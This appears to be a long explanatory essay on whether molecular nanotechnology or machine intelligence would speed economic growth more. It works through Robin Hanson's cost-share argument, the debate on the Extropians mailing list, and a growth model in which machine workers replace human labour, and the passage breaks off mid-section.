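# Whether nanotechnology or machine intelligence would do more to speed up economic growth

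## The two technologies and what it means to transform growth

Economists and technologists have disagreed for a quarter of a century about whether advanced nanotechnology or machine intelligence would do more to speed up economic growth. Nanotechnology could make manufacturing very cheap, and machine intelligence could do the same for labour. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2000 that machine intelligence would matter far more. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he reasons that manufacturing is a small part of a rich economy, while labour earns most of the income.

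Several different things go by each name, and some of the disagreement comes from that.

### Three meanings of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology today ordinarily means nanoscale materials and devices, which is not what Hanson and his critics are arguing about. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates US government research in the field, defines it in *About Nanotechnology* as the understanding and control of matter at dimensions of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). At that size some materials become stronger, conduct heat or electricity better, or change colour. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (2025)* lists uses in microelectronics, medicine, energy and farming, and puts the 2017 revenue of companies mainly engaged in nanotechnology research and development at $42 billion.

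Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposal for building objects by placing atoms or small molecules in specified positions. Its best-known advocate is Eric Drexler, an engineer whose books popularised the word "nanotechnology". *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), a set of notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes his idea of a nanofactory, a programmable machine of desktop size or larger. Its inputs would be simple, cheap molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Arrays of tiny devices would carry these molecules and bring reactive ones together in a set order, so that each bond forms in the intended place. Larger devices would then join the resulting blocks into bigger parts, and eventually into everyday-sized goods. With molecules spaced one nanometre apart and moving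 at ten centimetres a second, a single device could perform about 100 million reactions a second.

Nobody has built a nanofactory. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler explains that the machinery would constrain how reactive molecules move and leave the bonding to chemistry. It would not use tiny fingers to pick up single atoms, a picture he blames for a pointless controversy a generation ago.

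Writers often fail to distinguish nanofactories that make cheap goods from nanofactories that make more nanofactories. Drexler thinks that one nanofactory could build a second by producing several pieces that fit together. Hall (2024), in *Nanotechnology*, a primer for policymakers, goes further and makes copying part of the definition, requiring that the system be able to make all of its own parts. J. Storrs Hall, a fellow of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, holds that only machinery that is both atomically precise and self-replicating could bring a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Nanofactories that can copy themselves would multiply at a rate set by their own doubling time. Otherwise, their number would grow only as fast as other industries could build them, and they would mainly affect the price of goods.

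### Machine intelligence and emulated minds

Machine intelligence here means software, with robots where needed, that can do most of the work people do for pay, regardless of how engineers build it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic theory, uses a stronger standard, under which systems must be able to automate essentially all work. The difference matters a good deal because the tasks that are not automated may limit how fast the rest of the economy grows.

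One kind of machine intelligence is an emulated mind, or em, which is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to do that person's work. Hanson guessed in 2008 that copying brains offered the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century. AI systems that aren't copied from brains have since come much closer to that goal than any emulation.

To make an em, technicians would first scan one human brain in enough detail to record the location and type of every part of every neuron, including the branches that take signals in (dendrites), the fibre that carries them out (axon) and the junctions between cells (synapses). Neuroscientists would also need a working model of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Engineers would then assemble these models in a computer according to the scan. If the scan and models were accurate enough,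 the em should respond to any input as the original brain would, even if nobody understood how the brain thinks, and it might do so faster on powerful hardware. Hanson expected the scans and the hardware within a few decades and thought the models might well take longer.

Brain emulation has a long way to go. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and most wiring maps lack the molecular detail that would help modellers. The maps are improving. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, present a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system made by the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and partners. Enthusiasts soon made demonstrations of the fly's wiring playing video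 games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, pointed out that nobody has uploaded a fly and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not model the whole path from sensation to movement.

### The economic terms

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. World product is the total for all countries. "Growth" here means growth in real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for general changes in prices. To measure it, statisticians weight the change in each good's quantity by what people spend on it, but a new good has no earlier price to compare with. Real GDP is therefore not a count of physical output. As Phil Trammell said in an interview with the research group Epoch AI, it "is not a quantity". A technology could change daily life a great deal but have little effect on real GDP.

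A cost share is the fraction of total spending or income that goes to one sector or input. By Hanson's figures, wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so that is labour's cost share there.

The elasticity of substitution describes how cost shares change when prices change. It measures how readily buyers or producers switch to something when it gets cheaper. Specifically, it is the percentage change in the relative amounts they use for each one percent change in relative price.

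- With an elasticity of 1, buyers use twice as much of it relative to everything else, and its share stays at 10 percent.
- With an elasticity of 2, they use four times as much, and the share rises to about 18 percent.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much, and the share falls to about 7 percent.

The last case underlies the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Sectors with fast productivity growth shrink as a share of spending, so slow sectors come to determine how fast the whole economy grows. A bottleneck is an input or task that is necessary for production, hard to replace, and slow to improve.

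Doubling time is how long an economy, or a stock of machines, takes to double in size. For modest growth rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage rate, so an economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years.

### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. In an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, an invention that raises output by 10 percent once provides about five years of ordinary growth at once. A permanent move from 2 percent to 20 percent growth cuts the time output takes to double from about 35 years to about 4. If output starts at 100, after twenty years it reaches 149 without any invention, 163 with the one-time gain, and more than 3,800 with the faster rate.

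When a level effect is very large, it is hard for people living through it to distinguish from a growth effect. A tenfold rise in output is still a level effect if growth then falls back to 2 percent. Yet it equals about 116 years of growth at that rate, and if it arrived evenly over two decades, output would grow by about 14 percent a year, including the underlying 2 percent. Showing that nanotechnology would have only a level effect therefore settles little until we know how large the effect would be.

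Most inventions that felt revolutionary at the time did not raise the growth rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, a period that includes the spread of electricity, the car and the computer. Hanson makes a similar point about world product between 1950 and 2003, when no single technology had much visible effect on the series. These inventions may still have kept growth from slowing. Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean world product growing by more than 30 percent a year, enough to double it in about 2.6 years.

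### Past growth eras as a yardstick

The growth rate has changed by far more than that before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fitted curves to estimates of world product over two million years. The table compares the round figures from Hanson's 2008 essay with the results of the paper's two models.

| Era | Doubling time, round figure | Growth per year at that rate | Model 1: sum of four curves | Model 2: blend of three curves |
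|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 0.0003% | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years | 0.08% | 860 years | 909 years |
| (no clear era) | – | – | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 15 years | 6.3 years |

On the round figures, the farming economy grew some 250 times as fast as the foraging one, and industry 60 times as fast as farming. The models differ in how one era gives way to the next. In the first, Hanson added exponential curves together. He needed four for a good fit, and the curve with the 58-year doubling time has no obvious historical meaning; it seems to smooth the changeover to industry. In the second, he combined the old economy's output x and the new economy's output y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is a plain sum. A larger a makes the takeover more sudden, and an a near zero makes it very slow. The best fit had an a of 2.4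 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which grew alongside farming and improved it.

The two models fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but extrapolations depend on which one is used. One gives industry a doubling time of 15 years. The other gives 6.3 years, with the new mode overtaking the old only in 2020. Hanson's 2008 essay supposes that the next jump will again be 60-fold to 250-fold and puts the new doubling time at a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months, and only the 6.3-year figure gives a range close to his. The first model's own projections run from 18 days to four years.

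Both camps use this loose measure. Hall cites the same paper to argue that self-copying factories could start a new growth mode, although he gives the industrial doubling time as 25 years. Mike Treder, an advocate of molecular manufacturing, quoted Hanson on doubling times of a month or less in his 2005 essay *Next Big Thing* for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The passage he quoted is about machines that can do almost all human tasks.

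The early data are too weak to support firm conclusions. Hanson had 54 data points for two million years. Nobody measured output for nearly all of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population by assuming that people lived close to subsistence. The population figures are rough too. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson relied on two estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. For later millennia, De Long used figures that the economist Michael Kremer had used in 1993. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC. As far as he could tell, they came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

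Ben Garfinkel criticized the rival theory that growth sped up continuously as the world economy got larger. He found a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution at least as consistent with the evidence. In a long reply to his post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a careful case against reading discrete jumps into the record. Christiano argues that three separate exponentials, one for each era, have more adjustable parameters than one accelerating curve, so they ought to fit better even if growth sped up smoothly with random interruptions. Yet they fit terribly after 1500, the only period with tolerable data. He suspects that people take the three eras seriously mainly because of a folk sense that the farming and industrial revolutions were distinct events, which is no more reliable than the data. He grants that the switch from foraging to farming could in principle have produced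 a real break.

Hanson also tried a smoothly accelerating curve, but it fit much worse, with an average error of 10 percent, and implied infinite output in 2004. This is weaker evidence for the jumps than it seems, because each of his two models has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has two or three.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes on long-run forecasts, thinks it matters fairly little whether economic growth accelerated continuously or passed through separate modes. In *A note on historical economic growth* he argues that another great speed-up this century is plausible either way, though the case is somewhat weaker with separate modes, because the next speed-up need not follow the pattern of the last two. That seems right, but neither reading gives any reason to expect the next speed-up to come from one technology rather than another. Hanson turned to cost shares to find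 such a reason.

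## The argument that manufacturing is too small a share of the economy

Hanson made his estimate in July 2000 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts. Someone had suggested that the first company to build a molecular assembler could dominate the economy. Robert Bradbury, another member, disagreed and proposed asking Hanson how much of the economy was manufacturing. Hanson replied with a short estimate, then repeated it the next day and added a conclusion.

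### The calculation

The version in Hanson (2000), in *Re: No nanotech before AI*, has four steps.

1. Manufacturing is about 17 percent of the US economy.
2. Capital other than people's own skills earns about 30 percent of all income. Physical capital, such as machines and buildings, earns perhaps 20 percent.
3. Physical capital for manufacturing therefore earns about 3.5 percent of income (20 percent of 17 percent is 3.4).
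4. Nanotechnology is physical capital for manufacturing. If it suddenly made all such capital free, the gain would equal about one year's economic growth.

He added that cheaper labour in manufacturing would matter more, and that it would be "a huge deal" if AI or uploaded minds made labour cheaper in every industry.

The official figures of the time are close to Hanson's. *Gross Domestic Product by Industry for 1998–2000* (Lum and Moyer 2001) reports estimates from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles GDP. Manufacturing was 15.9 percent of GDP in 2000, down from 16.6 percent in 1997. Capital's share was 35.7 percent, but that includes returns to every kind of property and the earnings of the self-employed, which are partly pay for work. Even if we count all of it, free capital for manufacturing is worth 5.7 percent of GDP. That equals about a year and a half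 of growth at the 2000 US rate of 4.1 percent. In an economy growing at 2 percent, Hanson's figure of 3.5 percent would equal nearly two years of growth.

The third step assumes that manufacturers pay the same fraction of their income to physical capital as everybody else does, a fifth. Hanson has used a third instead. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999, revised 2001) put manufacturing at 15 percent of GDP and its physical capital at 5 percent. *Social Implications of Nanotech* (Hanson 2003) put manufacturing at about 15 percent of the cost of most consumer goods, and physical capital at about a third of that.

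His figure for manufacturing as a whole has also varied. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, he put it at less than 10 percent of US GDP. In a January 2010 talk, he said about 15 percent and called nanotechnology a long shot, though he acknowledged it might set off a cascade of other changes. The table compares these figures with BEA data from the Economic Policy Institute's *Manufacturing gross output and GDP as a share of national GDP, 1997–2013*.

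| Hanson's statement | His figure for manufacturing | US share of GDP, as later revised |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, revised 2001 | 15% | 15.5% in 1999, 13.9% in 2001 |
| 2000 | 17% | 15.1% |
| 2008 | below 10% | 12.3% |
| 2010 | about 15% | 12.2% |

His figure for manufacturing's share of the economy was too low in 2008 and too high in 2010, at least if he meant the United States. Correcting it does little to help the case for nanotechnology. If a fifth of manufacturing costs go to physical capital, a 10 percent share for manufacturing yields a gain of 2 percent and a 17 percent share yields 3.4 percent. The possibility that savings would cascade into other sectors is a bigger problem for his argument, because this calculation counts only the savings within manufacturing.

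The 2008 essay also supports the conclusion with an argument from diminishing returns. A tractor or a building has thousands of parts, and even a very large improvement in one of them usually improves the whole only a little. Further improvements to the same part help less and less. Hanson's example is the personal computer, whose power for the money doubled every couple of years while people using word processors hardly noticed. He applies the same reasoning to industries and concludes that no change confined to one small sector could cause a jump in growth.

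### Hulten's theorem and large changes

Economists have a general rule for sums like this one. The economist Charles Hulten proved it in 1978, for an economy with competitive markets and no waste in how it allocates resources:

growth in total output ≈ (the sector's sales ÷ GDP) × growth in the sector's productivity

If a sector becomes 1 percent more productive, it can make the same goods with 1 percent less of everything it uses. The freed resources are worth 1 percent of its sales, and in a competitive economy they can produce about that much value elsewhere.

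The formula weights a sector by its sales, which include the cost of the materials and parts it buys, whereas Hanson's 17 percent is a share of value added, which excludes them. According to the Economic Policy Institute figures, US manufacturing's gross output (roughly its sales) equalled 41 percent of GDP in 2000, when its value added was 15 percent. So if every American factory had learned to make 1 percent more from the same workers, machines and materials, GDP would have risen by about 0.4 percent. The weights for all sectors add up to well over 100 percent because the steel in a car is counted in both the steelmaker's sales and the carmaker's.

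Hanson's 3.5 percent is still the right figure for the question he asked, because he supposed that only manufacturers' spending on machines and buildings would fall. Anyone who expects nanofactories to save on labour, parts, energy and scrap as well should start from a much larger figure.

The theorem is exact only for very small changes, because large changes alter the shares themselves. For a large change, the formula understates the gain when the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and overstates it when the elasticity is below 1. A sector's share can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. Utilities produce about 1.5 percent of US GDP, but losing electricity would make the country much more than 1.5 percent poorer.

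The formula gives no sensible answer for a change as large as making manufacturing capital free. Hanson in effect counts what people would save if they went on using the same amount of it as before. That is roughly a minimum, provided the resources that now go into factory equipment can be used for something else. Manufacturers would surely use more equipment if it were free, and how much that adds depends on the elasticity of substitution; if substitution is easy, the gain could be many times larger. Hanson (1996), in *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, had himself warned the list against talk of an "effectively zero price". All prices are relative, he wrote, so people should say which price would be much smaller than which other.

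Cost shares also cover only what people already buy. A medical device that nobody can make yet has a share of zero, however much people would pay for it. If molecular manufacturing mainly produced new kinds of goods, an estimate based on today's spending would miss most of its value. Real GDP might miss much of it too, because it measures new goods poorly.

### How productivity growth shrank manufacturing

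Manufacturing's share is small today largely because manufacturers have been good at cutting costs, a result known as the Baumol effect. When factory workers produce more per hour, their employers can pay them more, and hospitals and schools have to raise pay to keep their staff. A nurse can't look after twice as many patients every twenty-five years, so care becomes more expensive relative to cars. With an elasticity below 1, people then spend a growing share of their money on care.

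According to Lum and Moyer's figures, real output of American durable goods, which include cars, machinery and computers, grew by 8.3 percent a year between 1997 and 2000, about twice as fast as GDP. But prices of those goods fell by 3.6 percent a year while the general price level rose by 1.6 percent, and the sector's share of GDP fell from 9.5 to 9.1 percent.

From 1950 to 2007, U.S. manufacturing output rose by just over 600 percent, slightly more than the 560 percent rise in real GDP, according to the Chicago Fed's *Is U.S. Manufacturing Disappearing?* (2010). Yet manufacturing fell from 27 percent of GDP to 12.1 percent in current prices. By 2009, 184 workers could produce what had taken 1,000 in 1950. The bank attributes the falling share to productivity growth, which held prices down, and to demand at home and abroad, which did not rise enough in response to the lower prices to keep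 the share up.

In *Expenditure Shares, Price Measurement, and True Relative Labor Productivity Growth* (Equitable Growth, 2016), Brad De Long examined how weakly demand for manufactured goods had responded to falling prices. On the official figures, the price of manufactured goods relative to GDP fell over 70 years to about 40 percent of its starting level. Multiplying manufacturing's old 27 percent share of the economy by 0.4 gives 11 percent, almost exactly its share in 2016. Taken literally, this means that people bought no more manufactured goods, relative to everything else, than if the price had never fallen.

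De Long doesn't believe it. He argues that manufactured goods are useful, so people ought to buy somewhat more of them when they get cheaper. He also suspects that statisticians have missed much of the improvement in the goods. His preferred guess is a price elasticity of about one half, with the true relative price down to 12 percent of its early postwar level. That would mean the quantity of manufactured goods has tripled relative to total output, and official statistics have understated economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. He bases this guess on how demand ought to behave, not on new price data. But the elasticity is below 1 in either version, which is the important part for Hanson's argument.

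With an elasticity below 1, each further fall in the price of manufactured goods applies to a smaller share of spending than the last. The postwar decades also provide evidence of how cheaper manufacturing affects growth. Goods became far cheaper relative to other things, and the leading economies kept growing at about their old rate. A critic can reasonably answer that a fall to 40 percent, or even 12 percent, over 70 years is very different from a collapse within ten years. The elasticity might also be different for goods that don't exist yet.

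The same history is a reason not to treat a small share as a small contribution. In 1950, Hanson's calculation would have started from a manufacturing share of 27 percent. The gains since then were real, even though they reduced that share.

### Manufacturing's share today

Manufacturing made up 9.7 percent of US output in the second quarter of 2026, according to BEA data cited in the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing*. That matches Hanson's "less than 10 percent," though the share fell to that level some years later than he claimed.

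That figure is in current prices. The decline is much smaller in constant prices, which are meant to track quantities. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing rose 75 percent between 1997 and 2025, while the US economy as a whole nearly doubled. Manufacturing's real output therefore fell by roughly a tenth relative to the economy's, while its share of GDP in current prices fell by about two fifths, from 16.1 percent in 1997.

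Some economists have gone further and said that manufacturing's share of real GDP has not fallen at all. In 2014, Martin Baily and Barry Bosworth of the Brookings Institution published a chart that showed a nearly constant share over several decades. Bloomberg View's *Shares of Real GDP Don't Give the Real Story of Manufacturing* (2018) explains the problem with this chart. Since 1996 the BEA has updated the prices in its real GDP calculation every year, so the real outputs of different industries no longer add up to real GDP. The gap grows with distance from the base year, which means that a "share" over several decades tells us very little. Karl Whelan, an economist who had written a guide to these data, called the calculation mistaken. Baily conceded that "constant" might be an overstatement, but maintained that falling relative prices explain much of the decline in manufacturing's share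 at current prices. Comparing growth rates, as above, avoids the adding-up problem.

Much of the growth in real manufacturing output since the mid-1980s comes from statisticians counting better computers as more computers. Fast productivity growth also does not explain all of the recent decline in manufacturing's share of the economy. Real manufacturing output grew by only 17 percent between 2007 and 2025, under 1 percent a year, while the economy grew by roughly 2 percent a year. Manufacturing's share therefore fell partly because its output grew more slowly than the rest of the economy, and not only because its relative prices fell.

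The share in current prices is the right one for Hanson's purpose because it measures what people now pay and could therefore save. But it covers only what Americans produce, and they also buy many imported goods that nanofactories could replace. De Long estimated in 2016 that without the trade deficit in manufactures, the sector would have employed 12 percent of American nonfarm workers instead of 9. A similar correction would raise manufacturing's share of output from 9.7 percent to about 13.

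The world share is higher. The UN Statistics Division's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure* puts manufacturing at 15.6 percent of world GDP, almost unchanged between 2015 and 2025. The UN measures this share in constant prices, as the World Bank's *Goal 9* explains, so its stability doesn't show whether the world is spending a smaller part of its income on manufacturing. If the current-price share is close to 15.6 percent, Hanson's method gives a worldwide gain of about 3 percent from free manufacturing capital, or 5 percent if capital receives a third of manufacturing income.

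### Whether nanotechnology would replace more than factories

On the day Hanson posted the calculation, John Clark, another member of the mailing list, objected that 17 percent was the wrong place to start. He argued that farming is just more manufacturing for a machine that assembles atoms. Most transport would disappear, since there is little point in moving things that you can make on the spot. Construction and much of the service sector would disappear too. Nobody would need a plumber or a mechanic if a broken thing cost less to replace than to repair, and nobody would need waiters or fast-food workers either.

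Hanson replied that Clark's "Nanotechnology" was evidently much better than his own "nanotech", and asked why anyone would settle for the lesser gift if Santa is giving things out. Clark's version could make table-ready food, give haircuts, plan trips and build bridges, next to anyone at any time. Hanson's was "just atomic-precision factories", and people would still have to work out how to use them to do anything else.

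Neither of them added up the sectors. The table does, using shares for the second quarter of 2024 from the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025). It starts with manufacturing and the sectors Clark named, and ends with wholesale and retail trade, on the generous assumption that shops and warehouses would disappear along with the factories.

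| Sector | Share of US GDP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Construction | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Transport and warehousing | 3.3% | 17.8% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 0.8% | 18.6% |
| Restaurants, hotels, arts and recreation | 4.5% | 23.1% |
| Other private services, including repair | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | 31.1% |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | 37.4% |

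If all of this became free and people kept using the same amounts, everything they buy now would take only 62.6 percent of current spending. Real income would rise by about 60 percent, equal to 24 years of growth at 2 percent. If only farming, construction, transport and manufacturing became free, the gain would be 23 percent, or about ten years of growth. These are one-time increases in the level of income rather than permanent increases in its growth rate, but a 60 percent gain spread over a decade would add almost 5 percentage points to annual growth during that decade.

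Hanson had met a similar argument that January. The writer Damien Broderick asked him to imagine a society in which half the people were paid to pray to the gods, until everyone lost their faith. Broderick suggested that much of a modern economy may be like that, with sales staff, trucks and skyscrapers all used to get goods to people who could soon make their own. Hanson answered that most people in skyscrapers do other useful things, and that the world economy already doubles every fifteen years. A change that in effect doubled it once would make a real difference to growth only if it took less than fifteen years, or if the economy kept growing in other ways at the same time. That seems right, but enthusiasts for nanotechnology do expect the change to take less than fifteen years.

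Hanson counted only the cost of machines and buildings, which is a fifth of manufacturing's cost, while Clark counted all costs, including wages. This change matters more than Clark's longer list of sectors. Counting all of manufacturing's cost multiplies the saving by five, whereas adding every other sector in the table multiplies it by less than four. Most of what customers pay for in a restaurant or on a building site is people's work, and a machine that does this work needs machine intelligence as well as a good body, however that body is built.

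Hanson had already distinguished between two technologies in *Dreams of Autarky*. Control over atoms could make physical capital cheap. A "genie" factory, as he called it, would take any design, set up the production process, control quality, deal with waste and recover from errors, all without people. It would make all of manufacturing cheap except for raw materials and basic product design, and he thought it would need artificial intelligence far beyond anything then available.

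Clark (2000) disputed that in *Re: No nanotech before AI*, listing six reasons why assembling atoms takes far less intelligence than assembling large parts. A worker on an ordinary assembly line has to handle thousands of kinds of expensive, fragile parts, no two quite alike, that fit together in complicated ways. A nanomachine would handle about twenty kinds of atom, which are cheap and don't get scratched. Any hydrogen atom is identical to any other, and a rod can be 27 or 28 carbon atoms long but never something in between. He also argued that biology would not exist if this were wrong.

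This argument is good for work inside a factory but much weaker for work on a building site. Hanson doubted that anyone could take a bridge design, throw "nanodust" at it and tell it to build the bridge over there. Hal Finney, who took Clark's side, named three reasons why construction is hard: flaws in the materials, flaws in the builder's technique, and irregularities in the place where the structure has to fit. He thought nanotechnology might remove the first two. The third would remain, and dealing with irregular ground is a large part of building on a riverbank.

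Bradbury argued that since bacteria assemble themselves without intelligence, engineers could focus on designing parts that fit together when shaken. Hanson accepted that clever design can replace clever assembly to some degree, but said this need not be cheaper and that nobody knew how far it could go. Clark granted that designing complex machines without AI would be as difficult as it is now.

Clark's point about repair is sound for anything portable, because people already throw away cheap appliances instead of paying someone to mend them. It is less convincing for plumbing, where somebody still has to install the new pipe. His point about transport depends on whether production would move close to the customer, which Hanson has long doubted. In a passage reproduced in the Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)*, Hanson says that people have learned too much from the personal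 computer and that "there is no general law of increasingly local production". Nanofactories might be cheaper to run in a few large plants, with trucks still carrying the goods.

Clark was right that a factory's usefulness extends beyond the manufacturing sector, and Hanson was right that most of the longer list needs machines able to do people's jobs. But Hanson's calculation cannot account for one of his own concessions. Clark had written that if a nanomachine can make another nanomachine, "the world will never be the same". Hanson replied that he would grant a largely self-reproducing factory, able to make its own components along with simple computers and machine tools, and that this was still just "nanotech". He did not say how long such a factory would take to copy itself, and nobody can work that out from manufacturing's share of GDP.

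## The argument that machine intelligence would transform growth

Hanson's case for machine intelligence, like his case against nanotechnology, rests on a simple kind of figure, here the two thirds of income that goes to wages. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay adds that much of the remaining third pays for labour indirectly, since a company's profits largely reflect earlier work by entrepreneurs. He calls human time and attention "the one permanent shortage in our entire economy". A good substitute for them would lower the cost of almost everything, while a better factory would mainly lower the cost of factory goods.

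### Labour's share of income

Two thirds is too high an estimate of labour's share of output in the United States today. Workers in American businesses outside farming received 52.8 percent of output in spring 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series began in 1947, and the share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. Another measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, so it somewhat understates labour's share.

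These lower figures hardly change the comparison with nanotechnology. Free labour would save 50 to 67 percent of income, which is 14 to 19 times the 3.5 percent that Hanson calculated for free manufacturing capital. Households would not automatically gain that much, because wages are also most of their income. They would gain if they owned the machines, or if the machines freed their time for something else they valued.

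Still, a one-time saving, however large, raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. To argue that growth would stay faster, Hanson needed a model of how an economy grows when it can make its own workers.

### How machines help workers and then replace them

Machines have taken over work for centuries while wages rose, so anyone who expects machine intelligence to break this pattern has to explain why. Hanson starts by observing that most tasks in an economy complement each other. For example, good car design is worth more when factories can build cars cheaply. But on any single task, people and machines are substitutes, because having both do it is usually a waste.

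In IEEE Spectrum he pictures the tasks as a landscape seen from the side. The higher the ground, the larger the advantage people have over machines, and gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are high up. Machines do the tasks under water, and people and machines do equally well at the shoreline. When machines get cheaper or smarter, the water rises. People lose the newly flooded tasks, but the tasks still on dry land become more valuable.

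Mass-produced cars had both effects in the 1920s, raising the pay of machinists and designers and lowering that of saddle makers and stable hands. The gains have outweighed the losses so far, but this depends on people having plenty of other tasks to move to.

### The growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, added machine workers to a textbook growth model. (The working paper has no date on it; Trammell and Korinek give 2001.) Output Y depends on technology and three inputs:

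Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including people's education and training. The exponents measure how much each input matters, so 1 percent more labour raises output by α percent. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, because M multiplies L. Machines that can do the same jobs as people are instead counted as part of labour, so L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is these machines. An extra machine worker therefore has the same effect as an extra person.

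Investors decide when to build machine workers. Computers lose value as newer ones get cheaper, so each year a computer has to earn enough to cover the interest on its price and its loss in value. If interest is 10 percent and computer prices halve every two years, that comes to about 45 percent of the price. A machine that could replace somebody paid $45,000 a year would be worth buying once it cost about $100,000. Until then nobody builds one, and wages rise along with output per person. Afterwards investors keep building machine workers until wages have fallen to the yearly cost of a machine.

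The model has a steady growth rate for each period. Let g be the growth rate of general technology, n the growth rate of the human population, and d the rate at which computer prices fall.

Without machine workers: growth = (g + αn + γd) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

With machine workers: growth = (g + (α + γ)d) ÷ (1 − α − β − γ)

In the numerator, labour's exponent α now multiplies the fast fall in computer prices instead of slow population growth. The denominator shrinks because labour joins the inputs that the economy can make more of.

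Hanson picked values he considered conservative. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that population grows by 1.5 percent a year and technology by 1 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years (a d of about 35 percent). His α is far below two thirds because he counts skills as capital. The exponents add to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70 percent.

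With these values, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent. The first four rows of the table are Hanson's cases, and the last three come from putting other values into his formula. All the rates are instantaneous, so 45 percent compounds to 57 percent over a year.

| Assumptions | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
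| People keep a fifth of labour's old share | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines can do every job, all exponents 20 percent higher | about 150% | under 6 months |
| People keep half of labour's old share | 18% | 4 years |
| Machines can do every job, computer prices halve every ten years | 12% | 5.6 years |
| Machines can do every job, computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

The last row is a problem for Hanson's argument because it shows that growth would be no faster than before if computers stopped getting cheaper when machines took over. Being able to manufacture workers roughly doubles the effect of any given technical progress. The remaining factor of five in the tenfold speed-up comes from applying a 35 percent yearly price fall to a quarter of the economy instead of a fiftieth. With these exponents, at least, the speed-up depends on decades-old trends in computing continuing.

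Some of Hanson's other assumptions, however, lower his estimate of growth. Growth theorists often assume that doubling every input at least doubles output, but he assumed that output would rise by much less. He also kept technical progress at a fixed pace even when the economy was growing ten times as fast.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience, so that more production means faster progress. Its results are very sensitive to small changes in labour's exponent. If computers take over enough work to lower that exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth becomes impossible and the economy accelerates without limit. A model in which this happens when computers gain another 1 percent of output is hard to believe, and Hanson based his main results on the version without learning.

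### What happens to wages

In the first period, wages rise with output per person, by about 2.8 percent a year with Hanson's values. Once machines can do every job, wages fall as fast as computer prices. A wage of $45,000 would drop to about $1,400 after ten years. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what people need to live on, if machines cost less than that to run.

Total income would meanwhile grow, and someone who owned a fixed fraction of all capital would be about 90 times richer after those ten years. Wages can still fall because the number of machine workers grows by about 80 percent a year, much faster than output, which reduces output per worker. Hanson compares this with Thomas Malthus's theory, in which population growth offsets every gain in production.

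Wages would do much better if customers insisted on human service for some things, perhaps because there is status in having a real person wait on them. If such jobs kept a fixed share of output, human wages would rise with the economy, and growth would be only somewhat slower, as in the 27-month case in the table.

### Emulated minds and the speed of the change

In the simplest model, machines become able to do every job at the same moment. Hanson also modeled a continuous range of jobs, ranked by people's advantage over computers. Computers do the jobs below a border in this ranking, and people do the rest. The border moves up as wages rise and computers get cheaper.

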